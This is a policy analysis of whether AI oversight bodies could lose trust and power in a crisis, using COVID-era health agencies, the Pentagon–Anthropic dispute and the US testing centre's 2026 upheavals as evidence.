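In a 2021 survey, 23 percent of public health workers reported being bullied, threatened or harassed over their jobs in the first year of the pandemic. *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* reports that other surveys found a rate of about 40 percent among those in leadership positions. The study also found that the share of adults who thought business closures justified threatening health officials rose from 15 percent in November 2020 to 21 percent in summer 2021.

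A man asked a Montana sheriff for weapons and a venue to duel the local health officer, whom he had never met. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, which collected this and similar cases from news articles, found that elected politicians also harassed health officials. In California, people stood outside a health official's house and shouted to the children inside that their parent was a murderer, according to *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*.

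Hundreds of state and local health officials resigned, retired or lost their jobs. Julie Ward and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University identified 222 departures up to January 2021, 36 percent of them at places that had reported harassment. Harassment did not necessarily drive those people out, since many were also exhausted or close to retirement. In *Navigating misinformation and political polarization of COVID-19*, a study of Milwaukee County, officials described colleagues quitting from burnout and leaving more work for those who stayed.

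State legislators then cut health agencies' powers. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health authority, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. In Ohio, Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto of a law that let them cancel health orders. Such laws can be reasonably defended on the grounds that emergency powers are meant for short events such as hurricanes, and that using them for more than a year undermines democratic government. Republican legislators in North Carolina made this argument, as *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* describes.

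British regulators lost money and staff after 2008 but kept their main legal powers. American health departments lost powers as well, probably because so many voters had felt those powers used against them. A legislature could likewise respond to an unpopular order about AI by taking away powers the regulator would need when a more dangerous model appeared.

### The CDC since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. On 9 June he removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, and two days later he began to appoint replacements. On 8 August a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his ill health fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer, David Rose. Later that month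 the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job, and at least four other senior officials resigned. *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, attributes the dismissal to her refusal to rubber-stamp Kennedy's vaccine policies, though Kennedy disputed this.

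The CDC then had no permanent director for almost a year. KFF Health News' *Demoralized CDC Workforce Reels From Year of Firings, Funding Cuts* reported that its acting head was also running the National Institutes of Health for part of that time. The agency's staff shrank by 27 percent, from 12,934 in January 2025 to 9,453 in March 2026, according to figures from the government's personnel office cited in the *State of CDC Workforce Report*. The report also collects testimony from CDC workers. One scientist predicted that the harm to Americans' health would be hard to measure because the cuts had damaged the agency's ability to collect the data needed. Workers who volunteer such accounts may be unhappier than most, but the problem is plausible, and it would be worse in AI oversight, where fewer people collect data to begin with.

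In January 2026 the CDC announced a shorter childhood vaccine schedule. This and other changes since October cut the number of diseases targeted by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. The administration argued that other rich countries, such as Denmark, recommended fewer vaccines, although according to KFF (2026) the new schedule made the United States an outlier. Kennedy predicted that the change would rebuild trust, but in a KFF poll, 53 percent of people who had heard about it said it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14 percent said more.

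On 16 March a federal court suspended the new schedule and the new advisers' appointments, as KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026) describes. One of the court's reasons was that Kennedy had skipped the usual process for choosing advisers without explaining why, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The government appealed in April. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported that by June the country had no working federal committee to recommend vaccines.

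In August the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz as CDC director by 51 votes to 44 (CBS News, *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*, 2026). Schwartz had promised senators never to "betray the science". When Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether she would defy unscientific orders from Kennedy, she replied that she did not believe he or the president would give any. Before she took office, Trump signed an executive order calling for fewer childhood vaccines. According to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the order was likely to have little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar changes and states were increasingly making their own decisions. By then 30 states had stopped relying solely on the CDC's vaccine advice (CIDRAP, *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*,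 2026). The health department kept changing federal policy where it could. It rewrote its COVID-19 vaccine guidance in September. In October it launched a programme on vaccine injuries (CIDRAP, *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*).

States that distrust the CDC can follow the advice of paediatricians' associations, which read the same medical journals as the CDC. A national AI testing body would be harder to replace, because outside evaluators such as METR can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

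#### Trust changed sides

| Pollster | Date | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | September 2023 | 88 percent | 40 percent |
| KFF | January 2026 | 55 percent | 43 percent |
| Harvard | Spring 2025 | 92 percent | 63 percent |
| Harvard | Spring 2026 | 34 percent | 67 percent |

The Harvard figures come from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). The two polls' results for Republicans probably differ because KFF asked about information on vaccines, which many Republicans doubt, while Harvard asked about health recommendations in general. Both found a steep fall among Democrats.

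In the Harvard poll, Democrats' trust fell by 58 percentage points in a year when the CDC closed no schools or businesses. So an agency can become partisan without imposing hardship on anyone, if one party takes control of it and the other believes it has stopped following the evidence. That belief may be correct, in which case lower trust is sensible rather than blind party loyalty. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reported that Brian Castrucci, whose foundation helped run the poll, wondered whether Republicans' support would drop again under a Democratic president. If it did, each party would trust the CDC only when its own side was in charge.

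The share of adults who trust local health departments fell much less, from 82 to 70 percent. Kennedy does not run them, and people may know someone who works there. A national AI institute has no local offices that could keep the public's trust.

### Denmark and Canada

The partisan split over COVID-19 was not inevitable. Trust in scientific information helps explain why conservatives in the United States responded to the virus differently from liberals, but it does so in few other countries, according to *Trust in scientific information mediates associations between conservatism and coronavirus responses*.

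Denmark closed its schools in March 2020, earlier than most of Europe, but surveys by the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen's team at Aarhus University found that trust in the health authorities stayed high. The main opposition parties broadly supported the early restrictions. The head of the Danish Health Authority also made clear that closing the borders was a political decision, not his agency's advice, so Danes who disliked the closure had no reason to blame his agency.

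Danish authorities were fairly open about bad news. In April 2021 they stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, and explained why. Petersen and colleagues tested this kind of openness in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Frank statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. An agency may therefore have to choose between getting people to comply now and keeping their trust for later.

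Denmark also had a serious failure in November 2020, when the government ordered farmers to kill all their mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the virus had spread from mink to people. The government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas. The agriculture minister resigned within weeks, and the affair remained a political problem for the prime minister for years. People were mostly angry at these politicians rather than the health agencies, perhaps because the politicians had announced the order themselves.

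Canada is a closer comparison to the United States. Eric Merkley and colleagues studied politicians' social media posts from the first weeks of the pandemic and found no member of parliament from any party who played down the threat. The consensus later weakened, and in early 2022 some Conservatives supported truckers who blocked central Ottawa to protest vaccine mandates.

The experience of both countries suggests that a crisis does less damage to expert agencies when party leaders agree about the danger. But two countries are weak evidence. Danes had unusually high trust in their institutions before the pandemic, and a dispute is less likely to divide everyone into two camps in countries with several large parties.

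### What the pandemic built

The pandemic also gave governments new capacities. In December 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, whereas a new vaccine usually takes years. The government had paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The FDA put the trial data online and had outside experts discuss it at a public meeting the day before the decision. The CDC set up a national system for detecting the virus in sewage, and in 2022 it awarded about $3 billion to state and local health departments, mostly to hire and train staff.

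The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that crises don't only weaken agencies. Trump's first administration attacked the CDC's advice and paid for the vaccines in the same year, so even a government that is hostile to one group of experts may spend heavily on another. Some of the new capacity has lasted. In August 2026, the FDA approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, which uses the same technology as the main COVID-19 vaccines.

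However, much of the money was temporary. In March 2025 the health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and other recipients, although a court later restored some of them. The growth was also uneven. Governments built up their ability to supply vaccines and tests, which most people wanted, while state legislators reduced officials' power to close businesses or order quarantines. After an AI disaster, a government might similarly pay for better defences against cyberattacks and new viruses but refuse to let anyone block the release of a model.

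### Could AI oversight bodies become partisan?

The burden of AI oversight falls mostly on companies. If a safety test delays a new model by a month, few people will miss a product they have never used. This limited effect on the public is oversight bodies' best protection against the hostility that health officials faced, but a company can pass the burden on to the public and blame the regulator. In 2024 Apple withheld new AI features from European customers, citing EU competition rules. If layoffs had left many voters dependent on AI tools for freelance work, a delay could reduce their income as well as inconvenience them.

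Secrecy is a greater weakness. Other scientists could eventually check the CDC's mask advice against the Provincetown study. An AI institute often can't publish its most important results, because a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous and developers want to protect trade secrets. CAISI, the US testing centre, already does some work in classified settings. Petersen's experiments suggest that reassurance without details would lower trust in an AI institute.

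An AI institute's advice would also have to change, perhaps faster than the CDC's did. Testers might clear a model in March and then find in May that better instructions brought out a dangerous ability they had missed. Experts would consider this normal, but a politician could use it to argue that the testers didn't know what they were doing. The institute may also have to warn about a harm that has never happened, whereas the CDC could point to cases and deaths to show that the virus was real.

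Lawmakers from both American parties held similar positions on frontier safety in 2026, but that agreement may not last. Republicans trusted the CDC at least as much as other Americans did in March 2020, yet most of them had stopped trusting its vaccine information by 2023. Few voters have heard of CAISI, so many would probably take their first opinion of it from a party leader. Ministers or the president also control who leads the main British and American testing bodies. If a president put a known ally or enemy of the AI companies in charge of CAISI, opponents might distrust its findings even if its scientists worked as before.

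At the end of 2026, AI oversight bodies were in a better position than the CDC, but largely because few people knew about them and they had placed few burdens on the public. A crisis would probably end both advantages.

### Shutting down a popular AI service on secret evidence

The hardest case for an oversight body would be a danger in a service that millions of people already use. In June 2026, the US government played a role in taking two models offline for 18 days, which shows that governments are willing to intervene in this way.

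Imagine that an AI agency's testers find a flaw in a chatbot with 20 million users in their country. The chatbot will correct the mistakes in a plan to make a dangerous virus if a user asks it a certain series of questions. The developer needs three weeks to fix the flaw. If the agency publishes the questions, people may try them on other companies' models that have the same weakness. If it keeps them secret, users will have to take its word that the danger is real. The agency orders the service to shut down and says only that the model poses a serious biological risk.

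The next day, small businesses can't answer their customers and students lose their tutor a week before exams. The developer announces that its own tests found nothing alarming. An opposition leader accuses ministers of punishing a company that had criticised them, and the agency can't rebut this without revealing what it knows. Three weeks later the service returns, and no attack has taken place. The agency's supporters conclude that the order worked, while its critics conclude there was never any danger.

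The three weeks without an attack are almost no help in deciding who is right. Suppose the flaw gave terrorists a 1 percent chance of attacking successfully in that time. Even if the agency had done nothing, there would have been no attack 99 times out of 100. But if an attack would kill a million people, the shutdown saved 10,000 lives on average. The agency would have been right to act, but it would have almost no way to prove it from what happened afterwards.

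TikTok is the nearest real example, although the worry was Chinese influence over a video app and the order came from Congress. In March 2024, after a classified briefing, the House of Representatives voted 352 to 65 for a bipartisan bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. But according to the Pew Research Center, public support for a ban had already fallen from 50 percent in March 2023, and it was down to 32 percent by the summer of 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without relying on the government's secret evidence. TikTok then went offline for about 14 hours, until Trump, who had tried to ban it himself in 2020, promised not to enforce the law for the time being. Support had fallen among both parties' voters, so the ban became unpopular without becoming especially partisan, and that was still enough to stop the government from enforcing it.

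The AI agency could limit the damage by ordering a narrower restriction. If the developer could block all questions about viruses within a day, most people could keep using the chatbot. A second laboratory could repeat the tests, and opposition leaders with security clearance could see the results. Their support would help only if the evidence was sound. In 2002 senior members of both American parties accepted secret intelligence about Iraq's weapons that turned out to be wrong, and their agreement widened the loss of trust. The agency could also promise to publish the questions once every affected developer had fixed the flaw, so outside scientists could check its judgment, though by then many people would have made up their minds.

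Doing nothing would not keep the agency out of politics either. If terrorists used the flaw and journalists discovered the testers had known about it, supporters of both parties would have good reason to distrust the agency.

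## Governments that need AI to manage a crisis

In the imagined shutdown, the government lost nothing when the chatbot went offline. Ministers would have found it much harder to order the shutdown if the same model had been processing unemployment claims. Premise 4 is that turmoil makes governments rely on AI to cope, and a government may hesitate to restrict a technology it can't do without.

### Three kinds of dependence

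A government can depend on AI in its operations, its finances or its strategy:

- Operational dependence means that a public service would stop without a particular model, so a restriction disrupts the government's own work at once.
- Fiscal dependence means that economic growth or tax revenue rests on AI companies. Restricting them costs the treasury money, whichever model the government itself uses.
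- Strategic dependence means that rivals or attackers have similar tools. They would keep theirs if the government gave up its own.

A simple example shows how operational dependence weakens a government's threats. A labour ministry pays claims with the help of one company's model and would need six months to replace it. Each month without the model would cause 10 units of harm through late payments. The oversight body finds a safety flaw and estimates that dropping the model would prevent 30 units of harm. The ministry tells the company to fix the flaw or lose the contract tomorrow. But the company can work out that dropping the model would cause 60 units of harm over the six months, twice what it would prevent, so it has little reason to hurry.

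If another supplier could take over within two months, the government would lose only 20 units by dropping the model, and the company would have to take the threat seriously. A crisis could undo this advantage. If layoffs tripled the number of claims, the government might lose 30 units for each month without the model, and two months would again mean a loss of 60.

The ministry could still credibly threaten to leave in six months. That may persuade a company that wants to keep the contract to fix the flaw, but it offers no protection if someone could exploit the flaw next week. The example leaves out the company's other reasons to fix the flaw, such as its reputation, so it exaggerates the ministry's weakness.

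### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic in 2026 tested how quickly a government can drop a supplier it relies on. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Its model, Claude, mostly turned large amounts of intelligence into readable summaries. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

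The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began just as the dispute peaked. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days, with a human still involved. No other company's model was running on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time.

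Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. In mid-February a senior official was ready to end the partnership but said there would have to be "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Most agencies had to stop at once, according to Werner's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use* (2026). But Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a six-month handover for the military. The government therefore acted slowly where it depended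 most on Claude, as the bargaining example would predict.

Even six months was slightly optimistic. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a memo that let commanders apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline if critical work had no viable alternative. The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

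But by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. He added that Maven, the system the military uses for targeting, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Some of the delay had little to do with dependence on Claude. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long, and many contractors could not easily tell whether their software relied on Claude. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Adapting the surrounding software, getting security approval and changing people's habits took much longer.

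Dependence therefore delayed this ban but did not stop it. The case is an imperfect test of oversight, though, because the Pentagon was punishing a supplier for demanding limits, not enforcing a safety rule. A minister may accept more disruption to win a public fight than to follow a testing institute's advice. A judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but Anthropic lost a separate challenge in an appeals court the next month (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

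### Cyber defence

The government made its clearest exception for cyber defence. Recorded software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's new model Mythos Preview despite the ban. The NSA was scanning its own systems for weaknesses, according to Curry's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was meanwhile negotiating access for other parts of the government. These reports relied on anonymous sources, but in June a presidential memorandum on military AI openly allowed a waiver for Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's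 *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

In this case, the Pentagon's dependence on Mythos did soften a restriction. The Pentagon could replace a model that summarised reports, because several companies sold good ones, but it apparently had no equally good substitute for Mythos for finding security flaws.

This is a bad sign for AI oversight, because the ability that makes such a model useful to the NSA also makes it dangerous. If a testing institute found that a new model could break into hospital computers, the security services might be the first to ask for it. A government could sensibly keep the model from the public and let its own defenders use it, but those defenders would then have a strong interest in letting the developer build the next model.

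### Benefits, policing and public money

Some agencies are also using AI to do the work of officials who have left. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration set out to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and it put an AI agent on its national telephone line. At the Department of Agriculture, the official who called human checks on AI unworkable blamed staff cuts. Neither agency lost staff because of turmoil, but an office facing a sudden surge in claims would also have too few people to check the AI's work.

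Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can persist with a faulty automated system for years. From 2015 the welfare department spread people's annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what they had reported, and sent out debt notices that were often wrong. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that making claimants disprove the debts hid the scheme's failures from the cabinet. But Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and staff could have gone back to checking cases by hand. Ministers had counted on the savings, so their reason to continue was more fiscal than operational. The government stopped relying on averaging in 2019, while facing a court case.

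Unrest can lead the police to adopt AI faster. During the riots in England in 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called for wider use of facial recognition. The government announced ten more camera vans in August 2025 but didn't begin consulting on a new legal framework until that December. In the EU, the European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but member states insisted on exceptions for police use in serious cases, such as terrorist threats, and won them before most police forces had come to depend on the technology.

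Restricting the most capable models would not shut down facial recognition or the AI that California uses to spot wildfires on camera, because neither is frontier AI. Such restrictions could disrupt emergency services if they came to rely on general-purpose models to answer calls and send out crews.

There is less evidence of fiscal dependence. Britain delayed its AI bill partly because it hoped to attract AI investment, but hoping for future income is a weaker form of dependence than relying on existing income. In June 2026 Trump said he was open to the US government owning stakes in major AI developers, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). A government that owned such stakes could lose money whenever its own testers blocked a product. If AI also came to supply much of a country's tax revenue, the finance ministry would have another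 reason to object to blocking products.

Governments sometimes restrict industries that bring in a lot of tax revenue. The British Treasury was collecting about £8 billion a year in tobacco duty when England banned smoking in pubs and offices in 2007. But that was before the financial crisis, and a government with a large deficit might have been less willing to risk the revenue.

### Why officials may stop checking

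Niu explains how dependence can grow without anyone choosing it. An official can approve a well-written draft in a minute, but checking it against the original files might take a day. Approving it is usually sensible, especially in an emergency, but over time power passes to whoever prepares the drafts. Niu takes the idea from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but relied on others to tell them what was happening. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. AI systems that search, rank and summarise documents could gain similar influence.

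Niu also looked for signs of this in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration deals with failures quietly, fewer AI failures should become public as a country puts more of its services online. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of online services was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the country had any publicly recorded AI incident the following year. But this estimate used only 80 observations and was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A second method did reach that level, though it could use only six of the countries.

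Niu acknowledges that one can't tell from the data whether a country has fewer failures or hides them. The data are also only loosely related to the theory, because the incidents include failures by private companies and the index measures online services in general, not how often officials approve AI-written drafts. The case for the Chancellor Trap therefore depends mainly on its logic and its historical examples.

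*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) links this kind of dependence to crowding out. Visible crises pull analysts away from preventing slower dangers, and specialists leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work. With fewer people able to question AI's decisions, handing more decisions to AI looks efficient, and the remaining staff get less practice. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the assumptions of a model set around 2049, when AI already allocates resources for governments, so they are not a forecast for today's institutions. Crises have already diverted government staff in a similar way, as when Brexit drew British officials away from other work.

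*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and police. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to the public. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers. There are exceptions such as Norway, which stayed a democracy after growing rich on oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

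This argument applies particularly to unrest, because police officers can refuse to attack a crowd and an automated force might not. A government that could predict and stop protests with AI would have less to fear from them, and so less reason to respond by regulating AI. No democracy was close to this position in 2026. The Pentagon's experience suggests that dependence on AI was still limited in places. One official told Vincent that the military's own AI platform could not run agents or connect to an inbox, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude.

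### Can governments reduce their dependence?

A large customer has power over its suppliers too. The Pentagon threatened to end Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, and to use emergency powers dating from the Korean War, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). A government could use the same power to improve safety by buying only models that have passed an independent test. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, sees contracts increasingly replacing laws in setting the rules for military AI, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

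But the Pentagon used its bargaining power to fight a developer's limits on the use of its AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI. Bargaining power helps oversight only if the government wants a safer model, and in a crisis the government may care more about getting a model quickly.

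Another reply is that using AI builds expertise. People who worked with Claude for months learned which of its answers needed checking, though Kahn worried that they would check its replacement for Claude's mistakes and miss new ones. One official quoted by Vincent only looks at work that staff have run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. This expertise is useful but narrow, because someone who can tell when a model has misread an intelligence report may not know how to test whether it could help design a virus. The people who gain it also work for the departments that most want to keep the model.

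Using several suppliers is the most direct way to reduce operational dependence on any one of them. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon has since added models from OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals also began calling small AI companies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend buying from a range of developers for another reason. A model follows rules its developer has chosen, so a government that relies on one model may let a company make decisions that belong to elected officials.

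Having several AI suppliers helps a government less if they behave alike. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, and OpenAI added safeguards against surveillance to its own Pentagon deal after a public backlash. If an oversight body restricted every model above a certain level of ability, the government would have no equally capable model to switch to.

### Restricting new models but keeping old ones

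A government can restrict the training or release of new models and still use the ones it has. It could therefore make many of the decisions that matter most for frontier safety without disrupting its daily use of AI.

| Kind of dependence | Effect of suspending a model in use | Effect of stopping a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Services stop until a replacement is ready | Services continue |
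| Fiscal | Companies lose current sales | Investment may fall, because investors are paying for future models |
| Strategic | Defenders lose a tool at once | Defenders fall behind if rivals keep advancing |

The distinction works well for operational dependence. A benefits office that uses last year's model loses nothing immediately if the government stops this year's training run. The government might have to make the developer keep the old model available, since companies tend to retire old models, and officials overwhelmed by claims might hope that the next version would clear the backlog. But the ministry in the bargaining example could support a halt on new models without putting any payments at risk.

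Keeping existing models available helps much less when a government's dependence on AI is strategic. The NSA used Mythos because it was new and unusually capable, and an older model would not have served the same purpose. A government that expected foreign hackers to soon have better models would be reluctant to stop its own developers, even if every public service could manage with existing ones. An agreement with rival countries could reduce that fear, although it would not bind criminals.

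Oversight is also harder when the danger lies in a model that the government already uses. The US government was willing to see two leading models go offline in June 2026, but such a decision is easier when most of the disruption falls on other people. That same month, Trump's memorandum barred companies from disabling or changing AI systems that the military depends on unless the government approved, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system would therefore have to ask the government, which was relying on the system, for permission to withdraw it.

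## What has weakened or strengthened AI oversight bodies so far

During 2026 the main American oversight body lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings. Britain's has about eight times as much money, and the European Union's has much stronger legal powers. None of the three has yet faced turmoil caused by AI, so their records can't directly test premise 5, but they do show what else weakens or strengthens AI oversight.

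### The American testing centre

#### A new name and new priorities

President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help the government evaluate frontier models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, and developers voluntarily let it test their models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Donald Trump returned to office and later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

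In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, CIO Dive reported. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to look for hostile influence in foreign AI systems. Ideology explains most of this change, and rivalry with China probably explains the interest in foreign systems.

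Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post from an advocacy group (MacKenzie), said the core mission would continue under a new name.

The testing record mostly supports the second view. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A testing taskforce had grown from six departments and agencies to more than ten, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the number of evaluations doesn't show what the testers looked for. Goldman found that officials now justified testing by citing immediate national security threats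 and talked less about existential dangers, so tests for loss of control may have become a lower priority.

#### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and dropped him within days. There are three accounts of why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said only that it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

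All three could be true, and together they suggest poor coordination and hostility to one company. Both make it harder for a body that needs rare skills to recruit. The America First Policy Institute says AI experts avoid government partly because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares. If a job at an out-of-favor company also disqualifies people, few candidates remain.

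Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). No reason was public at the time (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*), so his departure is weak evidence for any explanation. The head of NIST became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

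#### The end of public reports

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, gives two reasons. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They were also fighting over who should review such models, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

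The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports that complaint. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI.

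The order also asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. It says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Industry pressure seems to have influenced the order. Trump was due to sign a version with a 90-day review on 21 May, but cancelled a few hours beforehand. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called him to argue that the review would slow American companies in their race with China.

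There is less reason to blame the industry for CAISI's silence. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the news broke. A developer can support a testing body that cannot block its products, particularly if good results reassure customers.

Rivalry with China was also an argument for openness. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. In the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. CAISI could have published its overall conclusions while keeping any dangerous details secret.

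#### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Politico described this as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term in December. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new name may do little harm, but a vague definition could make it harder to tell which models a future law covers.

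Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry. Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

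In about April, Lutnick had already invited the two men to help manage CAISSI, and Cairncross was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was reporting that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hope CAISSI will become more prominent and perhaps get more funding.

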